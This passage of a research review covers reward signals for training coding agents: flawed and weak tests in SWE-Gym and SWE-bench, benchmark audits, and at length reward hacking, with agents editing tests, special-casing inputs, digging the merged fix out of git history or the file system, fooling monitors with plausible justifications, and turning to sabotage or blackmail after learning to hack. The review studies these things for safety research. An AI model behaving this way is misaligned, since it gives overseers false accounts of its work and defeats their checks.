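| Flawed tasks in the original set | Tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
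| Never solved | 57 | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved | 85 | 16.6% | 19.5% |

The filter saves computing time by removing tasks from which the policy learned almost nothing, but it keeps the 85 flawed tasks that influence the policy. After filtering, such tasks still supplied 19.9% of the groups with mixed rewards. The filtered set did no better than the original on average, although a single poor run makes the difference uncertain. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would have been 2.3 points instead of 0.9.

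Some rewards on flawed tasks are still correct. The researchers could disable all the flagged assertions and rerun the tests for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks. About 30% of the failed rollouts then passed, and the rest still failed. At least one rollout changed from failing to passing in 26 of 49 groups with mixed rewards.

In rare cases, a flawed task that is otherwise never solved produces a mixed group, and the reward can then reinforce bad behavior. Another moto issue is a request for paginated results (results split into pages) from one function, but the test also requires them from a second function that isn't mentioned in the issue. Of 40 rollouts, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one rollout changed the second function, which it had not been asked to do, and it was the only one to earn a reward.

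### Do stronger tests help?

The extra tests in the last row of the training table made no detectable difference. Zhang and colleagues turned their confirming scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. On those tasks, the average training reward fell by about 13 points. It fell by about as much when the team applied the new tests to patches from the audited runs, which had not trained with them. In the two runs the team could compare, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often, so it had hardly adapted to them.

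Wrong patches didn't become more common without the new tests, either. On the 143 tasks, the new tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches throughout training, so there is no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the gaps. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so a policy could have started writing fewer of them without scoring higher.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Arctic-SWE*. They started with 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, and confirmed for 17,861 of them that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. A language model then wrote plausible wrong patches and unusual correct ones for each task, and scored them with the program that computes the training reward. The tests accepted a wrong patch in 30.0% of the tasks and rejected a correct one in 17.6%.

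Some of these tests check almost nothing. One issue reports that the image library Pillow crashes when inverting a black-and-white image. The reward depends on a single test, which calls the function but ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns full reward.

Liu and colleagues had a model write stronger tests for the tasks whose tests were too weak. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new. The run with stronger tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every matched step. It reached 59.1% after 200 updates, while the other run never got above 55.5% in 350 updates. Repeated runs of the team's recipe differ by roughly 2 points, less than this lead of at least 3.6 points, but the team did only one run with each set of tests.

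| | SWE-Gym audit | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 9 billion | 4 billion |
| Training tasks | 512 | 4,889 |
| Tasks with stronger tests | 143 | nearly all |
| Main target of the new tests | damage to existing behaviour | incomplete fixes and shortcuts |
| Runs per version | 3 | 1 |
| Effect on SWE-bench Verified | −0.1 points | at least +3.6 points after 200 updates |

The two results don't necessarily conflict. In a sample from training, the extra tests in the SWE-Gym experiment caught only a quarter of the wrong patches, and more than half of all the wrong patches in the sample belonged to tasks that had no new tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, the old tests for every task accepted a known wrong patch, so there was much more to correct. The gain would therefore probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

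The kind of test probably matters too. Every extra test in the SWE-Gym experiment passes on the original code, so these tests check that existing behavior still works. In two of the three collections used for *Arctic-SWE*, 84% of the new tests fail on the original code, so they check whether the patch makes the requested change. A policy trained with them has to solve more of the issue to earn a reward, and a benchmark's fail-to-pass tests also measure whether a patch solves the issue.

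Part of the gain might come from giving the policy more groups it can learn from, rather than from correcting wrong rewards. Stronger tests fail some rollouts in groups where all eight would otherwise pass, and the policy can learn from the resulting mix of passes and failures. By update 250, the policy trained with the old tests had solved 40.9% of the tasks in all eight rollouts of a group, and training dropped those tasks. With the new tests, the share was 29.0%.

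Liu and colleagues also tested whether selecting better tasks helps. They trained one model on 7,500 tasks that had passed all their checks, some with a rewritten issue, and another on 7,500 tasks, most of which had failed. The first model scored higher at all five matched steps. This agrees with the SWE-Gym result, which also came from one run per set.

### The Qwen team's task-quality judge

*The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that the Qwen team built to judge whole SWE-Universe tasks instead of individual assertions. The agent explores the repository, runs commands, and decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. The team takes a majority vote over several runs.

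On tasks labelled by people, the best version judged whether the tests match the instruction with 76% precision and 87% recall, so about a quarter of the tasks it approves on this point probably still have mismatched tests. It was much more reliable at detecting unclear instructions, which included tasks of only a few words and tasks that referred to private Slack discussions.

The Qwen team also found that never-solved tasks were much more often of low quality than tasks with high solve rates. When it trained an internal model only on tasks that the judge approved, scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro improved compared with unfiltered training, while scores on Verified stayed about the same. The team shows only training curves and doesn't report repeated runs, so this is weaker evidence than the SWE-Gym experiment. (The team also monitored how agents earned their rewards, which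 is a separate safeguard against reward hacking.)

Judging tasks without running alternative patches may be good enough for many purposes. In the SWE-Gym audit, a single reading by Claude Opus 5.5 matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and a single reading by GPT-6.1 Sol matched it on 95%. The full audit cost at least $1.30 per task. Nobody has yet tested whether training on tasks selected by a single reading works as well as training on tasks selected by the full audit.

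### The benchmarks have the same problem

Researchers measure most of these training gains on benchmarks whose tests come from pull requests too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, despite the vetting before the benchmark's release:

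- In 35.5%, the tests require a particular implementation. For one issue in the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so other valid solutions crash with an import error.
- In 18.8%, the tests check extra behaviour. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.
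- The remaining 5.1% have other problems.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it remembers the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it knew from Django's release notes about a parameter that the tests required. The policy had the same advantage with the pandas warning.

OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, in which a human made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

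Dan and colleagues went further for SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89:

| Main defect | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Grading program or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
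| Other | 15 | 6 |

For 223 of the 480 repaired tasks, the team changed only grading files, for example to stop the grader from running a whole repository's tests when it needed only a few. The total therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the old grades were wrong. To validate repaired instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the reference patch implemented each one, and the result had to pass the hidden tests.

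### How many passing patches are wrong?

Audits of failed tasks mostly find tests that are too strict, so researchers have to examine passing patches to find tests that are too weak.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* checked the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The official evaluation runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write tests that behave differently on the agent's patch and the reference patch, and found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. Combining both checks, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' resolve rates by about six percentage points.

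Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, found a similar rate of differences with FEAgent, a system in which language models predict how two versions of a program will behave on chosen inputs. Of 331 passing patches by an agent based on GPT-OSS-120B, FEAgent flagged 109, and running the code confirmed that 94 (28.4%) behaved differently from the reference patch. Kachroo and colleagues point out that a difference doesn't prove a patch is wrong. If 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong, as in the hand inspection, they would make up about 8% of the 331.

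Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the highest estimate for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents and had GPT-5 write stronger tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for code near the fix that existing tests didn't run. It then created wrong versions of the reference patch that still passed, and wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

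Some of those rejections may be unfair. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests. Excluding these tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%. Their main example shows how hard it is to judge whether a test is too strict. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program, and 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't convert non-text passwords, such as integers, to text. The reference patch does convert them, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. This test might therefore be too strict by the standard of the SWE-Gym audit.

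An earlier attempt, *UTBoost* (2025), found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and errors in how the original evaluation program read test results. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, its added tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, or about 1%. A low number of rejections can therefore just mean that the added tests are weak.

| Source | Passing patches | What was counted | Share |
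|---|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | from 3 agents | wrong (estimate) | 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | fail stronger tests | 15–20% |
| Kachroo and colleagues | 331 | differ from the reference patch | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues (SWE-Gym) | 1,854 | break existing behaviour | 26% |

A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. The higher figure for SWE-Gym may be due to weaker tests, a smaller model, or both.

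### Reading the scores

Resolve rates on these benchmarks count some wrong patches as correct and some correct patches as wrong. DeepSWE resolved 42% of SWE-bench Verified. If 11% to 20% of its passing patches were wrong, removing them would lower its rate to between 34% and 37%. But in 59.4% of OpenAI's 138 tasks (82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark), the tests or descriptions may have made DeepSWE fail when it deserved to pass. The 42% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

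Scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro are probably much too low. Liu and colleagues tested the same models on both versions:

| Model | Original Pro | Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 25.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 31.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 39.6 | 70.2 |

Dropping 89 tasks accounts for little of the increase. Even if the trained 9-billion-parameter model had failed all 89, removing them would have raised its score only from 39.6% to about 45%. Most of the increase must come from clearer instructions and better grading.

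The old version also understated differences between models. The two trained models are 1.3 points apart on it, compared with 10.5 on V2, and training appears to improve the larger model by 7.7 points, compared with 21.4 on V2. A flawed benchmark can therefore make the difference between two rewards look smaller than it is.

High scores on V2, such as Claude Opus 5's 99.4%, may include patches that pass the tests but are wrong. Dan and colleagues dropped 33 tasks with weak tests, but their engineers wrote almost no new tests for the rest. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

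Tests that require the developer's function name or wording can also bias comparisons between test rewards and execution-free rewards, because they favour patches that resemble the reference patch. A policy trained on similarity might therefore score slightly higher on a benchmark with such tests than its patches deserve. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

These errors also affect reward models that learn from test results. R4P learned to judge patches from SWE-Gym, and Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the SWE-Gym tasks they assessed have a test that rejects some correct fix. R4P's 72% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified is its rate of agreement with test results, so some of the verdicts counted as mistakes may have been right.

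## Passing the tests without solving the task

A wrong patch can pass a weak test by accident and earn a reward. Reward hacking begins when the policy finds a way to earn the reward without solving the task, and training then makes that behavior more common. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive, in which the agent actively exploits a leak or a weakness.

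Most hacks of test rewards fall into three groups:

- Altering the tests, their expected results or the program that runs them.
- Special-casing, meaning code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers.
- Recovering the merged fix from history left in the repository, from the web, or from memory of the training data.

When the policy copies the merged fix, the patch is correct, so the reward isn't really a false positive. But the update trains the policy to look for existing fixes, which is useless on an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

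A reward hack can look like a breakthrough at first. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the company's Laguna M.1 model gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the gain didn't appear on other benchmarks, and they traced it to a reward hack.

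### What agents did in the Qwen team's training tasks

The Qwen team had an automated reviewer read complete rollouts by Qwen-Turbo, an internal model, and label behaviour that could lead to a hack. The team had already taken some precautions. It had removed commits made after the original pull request from the repositories, and it had cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred and how often those rollouts passed the tests:

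| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | | 60.0% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up information about the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Basing the patch on how the grader probably works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tailoring the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
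| Altering the test runner or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Retrieving the solution was the only behavior associated with a much higher pass rate. In one such rollout, the agent identified the pull request that had fixed its issue and requested the diff. These rollouts accounted for about 5% of all passes, so they had little effect on the average reward at this point. But they passed more often than the rest, so training could make them more common.

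The Qwen team takes the lower pass rates in the last five rows as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of those behaviours. This is plausible for altered tests, since a grader can restore the originals. But agents may resort to such behaviour mainly on tasks where they are stuck. A pass rate of 41.5% could then still be higher than they would have achieved honestly. Averages over all tasks don't show which rollouts would earn higher rewards within a GRPO group.

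The labels are also broad. One rollout counts as altering tests because the agent added a file to Django's test directory, apparently to reproduce the bug. The table therefore counts behaviour that could lead to a hack, some of which was probably harmless.

### Penalising the route to a pass

The tests evaluate only the final code, so the Qwen team added a monitor that checks how the agent produced it. The monitor compares the agent's commands, network requests, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. If a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the trainer penalizes the tokens involved.

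The team adds to the list during training because a fixed list would become outdated as the policy learned other shortcuts. After each stretch of updates, the team samples new rollouts, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An agent reviews them for new shortcuts, and the team adds the ones that recur.

The team compared training with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. A hacked pass is a rollout that passes the tests and triggers the monitor, and a clean pass is one that passes without triggering it. Adding the two gives the ordinary resolve rate:

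| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | no | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| | yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | no | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| | yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | no | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| | yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
| Average | no | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
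| | yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

On average, hacked passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the ordinary resolve rate fell by almost eight points, so a trainer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that hacked more. Late in the unmonitored run, clean passes dropped sharply while the test results stayed high.

The monitor increased clean passes mostly because agents attempted more tasks without hacking, and it did not necessarily make the model better at fixing bugs. Without the monitor, 37.76% of rollouts triggered its patterns, and about 65% of the others passed. With it, almost no rollouts triggered a pattern, and about 61% of the others passed. The unmonitored policy may have hacked mainly on hard tasks, which would inflate its pass rate on the rest. Testing both models without access to the merged fix would compare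 their skill more fairly.

The same monitor also determines which passes count as clean, so a hack it misses counts as a success and an honest solution that triggers one of its patterns counts as a failure. This favours the model trained with the monitor, because training penalised only the kinds of hack that the monitor detects. Some of the fall in hacking could be a shift to kinds it doesn't detect. The regular reviews make this less likely, but an independent check of the clean passes would be more convincing.

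### Do current models look for the answer?

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain (2026) of the coding-tool company Cursor audited rollouts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Scores dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access.

At NVIDIA, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, examined how much different restrictions help. They ran three open models three times on each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. Future commits were absent from the repositories in every setting. Three language models judged each rollout, and the majority decided whether the agent had tried a shortcut and whether it had helped:

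| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on: tried a shortcut | 60.7% | 84.7% | 90.1% |
| Network on: passed with a shortcut's help | 35.7% | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| Network on: passed | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Network off: tried a shortcut | 58.7% | 83.3% | 91.0% |
| Network off: memory of the real code helped | 25.2% | 23.4% | 33.9% |
| Network off: passed | 71.2% | 75.1% | 76.9% |
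| Network on, told to work independently: tried a shortcut | 14.2% | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Network on, told to work independently: passed | 73.4% | 75.3% | 76.9% |

Cutting off the network lowered the pass rates by only 9 to 13 points, although far more rollouts had passed using a shortcut. The models evidently looked up many answers that they could have worked out. The lookups therefore inflate benchmark scores by less than the raw hacking rates, but rewarding them in training would still reinforce looking up answers.

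Cutting off the network hardly changed how often the models tried, while an explicit instruction to work independently reduced attempts by more than three quarters. The instruction takes little effort to add and seems worth including. However, Ludwig and colleagues tested finished models. A model still in training could learn to ignore the instruction if doing so still earned the reward.

The figures for memory are the least certain. Two of the researchers checked 100 rollouts that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next produced with the network off. They found a successful shortcut in 24 and the judges found one in 30, but the researchers and judges agreed on only 12. It's hard to tell from a rollout whether an agent remembers a fix or is working it out.

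Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models still search for the answer when a task is unpublished and the environment doesn't contain the answer. Gui chose 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM that models solve only some of the time. Nine models attempted each task three times. They could read the code but not change it, the network was off, and Gui had removed all future commits from the repositories.

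Gui sorted the attempts by severity. In the mildest, the model looks for later commits through ordinary version control. In more serious ones, it searches Git's internal storage for commits that no branch refers to. In the most serious, it searches the machine outside the repository for a newer copy of the source code or for hidden tests.

Nearly every model made such attempts, and more models tended to make them on harder tasks. In one Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the repository might still contain the fix. It searched the history, the internal storage, the network and the file system, found nothing, and then settled on its own plan.

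The models differed a lot. Ten of the tasks come from FFmpeg and LLVM. One of them concerns a build failure, where inspecting installed packages is a normal part of the work. These are the results for the other nine:

| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 each |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 each |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo V2.6 Flash | 3 each |
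| Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 each |

Gui concludes from the result for Opus 4.8 that Anthropic has fixed the reward hacking reported in earlier Claude models. Jain's audit gives a reason to doubt this, because Opus 4.8 Max often retrieved fixes when it could. The two tests used different tasks, tools and instructions, so a model can evidently look honest in one setting and not in another.

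The counts may also overstate the problem. Listing the system's source directories counts as a severe attempt, although an engineer might do it for ordinary reasons. Because the agents couldn't edit or build anything, they had fewer honest ways to make progress than in normal work.

Gui believes models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answer. The Qwen team's unmonitored run shows that training can have this effect. But Gui didn't train any models, so the traces alone can't show where these models learned it.

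### When the tests contradict the task

Retrieving a fix is weak evidence of whether a model would knowingly write wrong code to pass a test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench*, using tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. They had a language model change the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench so that they conflicted with the task descriptions. The one-off version has a single wrong expected value, while the conflicting version has two checks that require different results for the same case.

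In checks on the SWE-bench tasks, both the reference patch and an empty patch failed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off contest tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. These models are from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

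On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. Restoring the original tests stops these edits, but not the other methods that GPT-5 and o3 also used: special-casing, changing how the program compares values, and making a function return different results on repeated calls.

Several changes reduced cheating considerably:

- On conflicting contest tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%.
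- On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for a human lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It helped Opus 4.1 much less.
- Hiding the tests lowered the rates to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

In most training on repository tasks, the fail-to-pass tests are already hidden from the agent, so the high rates above don't apply directly. They matter more for trainers who show the agent tests as feedback. If such a test requires something the issue doesn't specify, as many tests in SWE-Gym do, the reward trains the policy to prioritize the test over the issue.

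Models cheated more on easier tasks in ImpossibleBench, the opposite of what Gui found. This may be because a cheater in ImpossibleBench still has to pass all the unaltered tests, which takes a good understanding of the code. Searching for an existing answer doesn't take that understanding, so agents may be most likely to try it when they are stuck.

### How well do models detect hacks?

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model was highly effective at recognising hacks on contest problems when the case was unambiguous. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on contest problems but fewer on the SWE-bench tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

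In some of the cases the monitor missed, the model gave a plausible justification for its code. In one Django task, Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the old name to take precedence. It wrote code that passed the test and said this preserved backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation, although the code contradicted the task.

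*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) covers a wider range of hacks. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them harmless. The hacks fall into 54 categories, from altered tests to code that games a quality score. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and software engineers checked them.

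The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it saw a group. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that were flagged. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hacked and harmless conversations, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 caught 45% of the hacks. It is still very poor, because on the full benchmark labelling everything harmless would score about 33% and flipping a coin about 50%. Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm, but it missed most of the hacks.

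As with R4P, judging in groups helps, and GRPO already supplies several rollouts per task. But the detectors identified the type of hack less reliably when more of the group was hacked. If this also holds in training, a monitor would become less reliable as a hack spread through the policy's rollouts.

TRACE may be harder than real monitoring because its hacks are synthetic and deliberately subtle. Monitoring is also easier when, as with the Qwen team's monitor, it only requires detecting that an agent opened a particular pull request. TRACE is more relevant to hacks that depend on intent. The detectors did much worse on those, often failing to flag a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the result.

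### Does learning to hack spread to other misbehaviour?

Hacking learned during fine-tuning can carry over into reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026), models learned to hack when just 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained hacks. The behavior resurfaced during reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of tasks. This is a risk when training begins by imitating a stronger model's sessions, because a filter that checks only whether the tests passed can let through a few hacked sessions.

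Models differ in how readily they generalise from one exploit to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some exploits and testing them on others. After this training, GPT-OSS models used the new exploits more often whether or not they were told to hack, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly told to.

A more serious worry is that a model that learns to cheat on tests might also start to deceive people or resist oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in November 2025. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in that study that learned to hack coding environments also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is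 acceptable.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 contest problems with wrong tests and described possible hacks in the prompt. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. The researchers then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight come from conversations in which another model probes for harmful behaviour. The other two measure whether the model tries to stop a new monitoring system, for example by blackmail, and whether it frames a colleague to gain influence.

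Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, and it didn't rise in runs where they never learned. Two changes prevented most of the increase:

- Repairing the environment so that the hacks no longer worked.
- Adding an inoculation prompt, which included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

With the prompt, the models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. A likely explanation is that only cheating against instructions teaches a model that it is the kind of system that misbehaves. The prompt limits the side effects of hacking, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate or the code better.

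Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than without the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary hacking runs. A model's statements about hacking are therefore a poor predictor of how it will change when it learns to hack.

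Other results are weaker. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute also tried to replicate the Anthropic study. They found low rates of misalignment, with error bars too wide to conclude much about inoculation prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o stayed at 0% on the main misalignment measure after fine-tuning on examples of hacking, although an internal feature linked to a toxic persona became more active.

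The effect is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the model and the training. Jose and Stastny used one model, told it about the hacks, and gave it tasks it could pass only by hacking. The effect may be smaller on ordinary repository tasks, where hacks are mixed with honest solutions.

### Which hacks does an execution-free reward remove?

Because an execution-free reward doesn't depend on test results, it removes the hacks that target tests. Copying the merged fix still works, however, and a judge can be open to persuasion. The following comparison is an inference from how the rewards work:

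| Hack | Test reward | Similarity reward | Judge without tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering tests or the test runner | works unless the grader restores the originals | usually lowers the score | gains nothing unless it misleads the judge |
| Special-casing tested inputs | works if the policy can see or guess the inputs | usually lowers the score | works only if the judge overlooks it |
| Copying the merged fix | earns as much as any passing patch | earns the maximum | earns a high score if the judge recognises the fix as correct |
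| Adding persuasive or superfluous text | no effect | usually lowers the score | may raise the score |

A similarity reward encourages copying more than a test reward does. Suppose all eight patches in a GRPO group are correct, but one reproduces the merged fix from memory and scores 1.0 on similarity, while the other seven are independent solutions that score 0.7. With a test reward, all eight get 1, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. With a similarity reward, the remembered fix gets an advantage of +2.65 and each independent solution gets −0.38, so training would favour recall.

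SWE-RL's policy had no tools, so it couldn't search the web or the repository's history. It could still reproduce a memorized fix if its base model had been trained on the later version of the project. The experiment by Ludwig and colleagues suggests that blocking the network doesn't prevent this. Trainers could reduce the problem by using pull requests merged after the base model's training data ends, but this would exclude most of the old data that makes similarity rewards attractive.

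Researchers disagree about whether recall is cheating. Gui considers it legitimate because the knowledge is already in the model, whereas Ludwig and colleagues consider it a shortcut if the agent acts on what it recalls. Although knowing a library well is useful to any programmer, a policy rewarded for reciting merged fixes may not get better at private code or new bugs, where most users need help.

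Models can also exploit judge-based rewards. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, it first used judges that read the source code and looked at fixed screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code because this raised their scores. The team's live-browser judge avoided this problem, but it has to run the code.

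## Code quality that neither reward measures

A patch can fix the bug honestly and still be one that a project shouldn't merge. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, using quality definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. Besides correctness, Kadam covers the first three qualities below, and the fourth matters whenever a model edits existing code:

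- Maintainability is how easily developers can understand the code and change it later. It includes readability, which depends on naming, structure and documentation.
- Security is the absence of weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.
- Efficiency is the time and memory the program needs, usually compared with a reference solution.
- Edit size should be no larger than the task requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, use the term over-editing for a working repair that changes more code than the bug requires.

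### What each reward encourages

Most of this table is inference from how the two rewards work. An asterisk marks statements that training experiments on short programs support.

| Quality | Test reward | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | no effect* | favours the developer's names, comments and structure |
| Security | unsafe code costs nothing unless a test attacks the weakness, so security can get worse* | favours the developer's choices, safe or unsafe |
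| Efficiency | slow code costs nothing unless the tests run out of time* | favours the developer's algorithm, fast or slow |
| Edit size | extra edits cost nothing unless they break a test* | extra edits lower the score, but so does leaving out the developer's unrelated edits |

A similarity reward plausibly has an advantage here, because developers usually know their project's conventions and a policy that imitates their merged patches may learn them. But the policy would also learn the developers' mistakes. If the reference patch opens a security hole, an exact copy scores 1.0 and a safer version scores less. Both effects are untested, because the studies of similarity rewards measured whether the patches worked, not how well they were written.

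A judged-equivalence reward probably behaves more like a test reward, since the judge compares what two patches do and not how they are written.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, four of which had passed, and found none that a project could merge as it was:

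| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from failures of core functionality, the problems were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones. Four passing patches are far too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this result if tests measure little besides behaviour. METR estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue, so these patches could still have saved time.

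In the second, larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or a model had written each patch, and METR asked them not to object to missing tests.

The maintainers would have merged only a third to a half of the passing patches. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written reference patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68 and concluded that about half of the passing patches would still not be merged.

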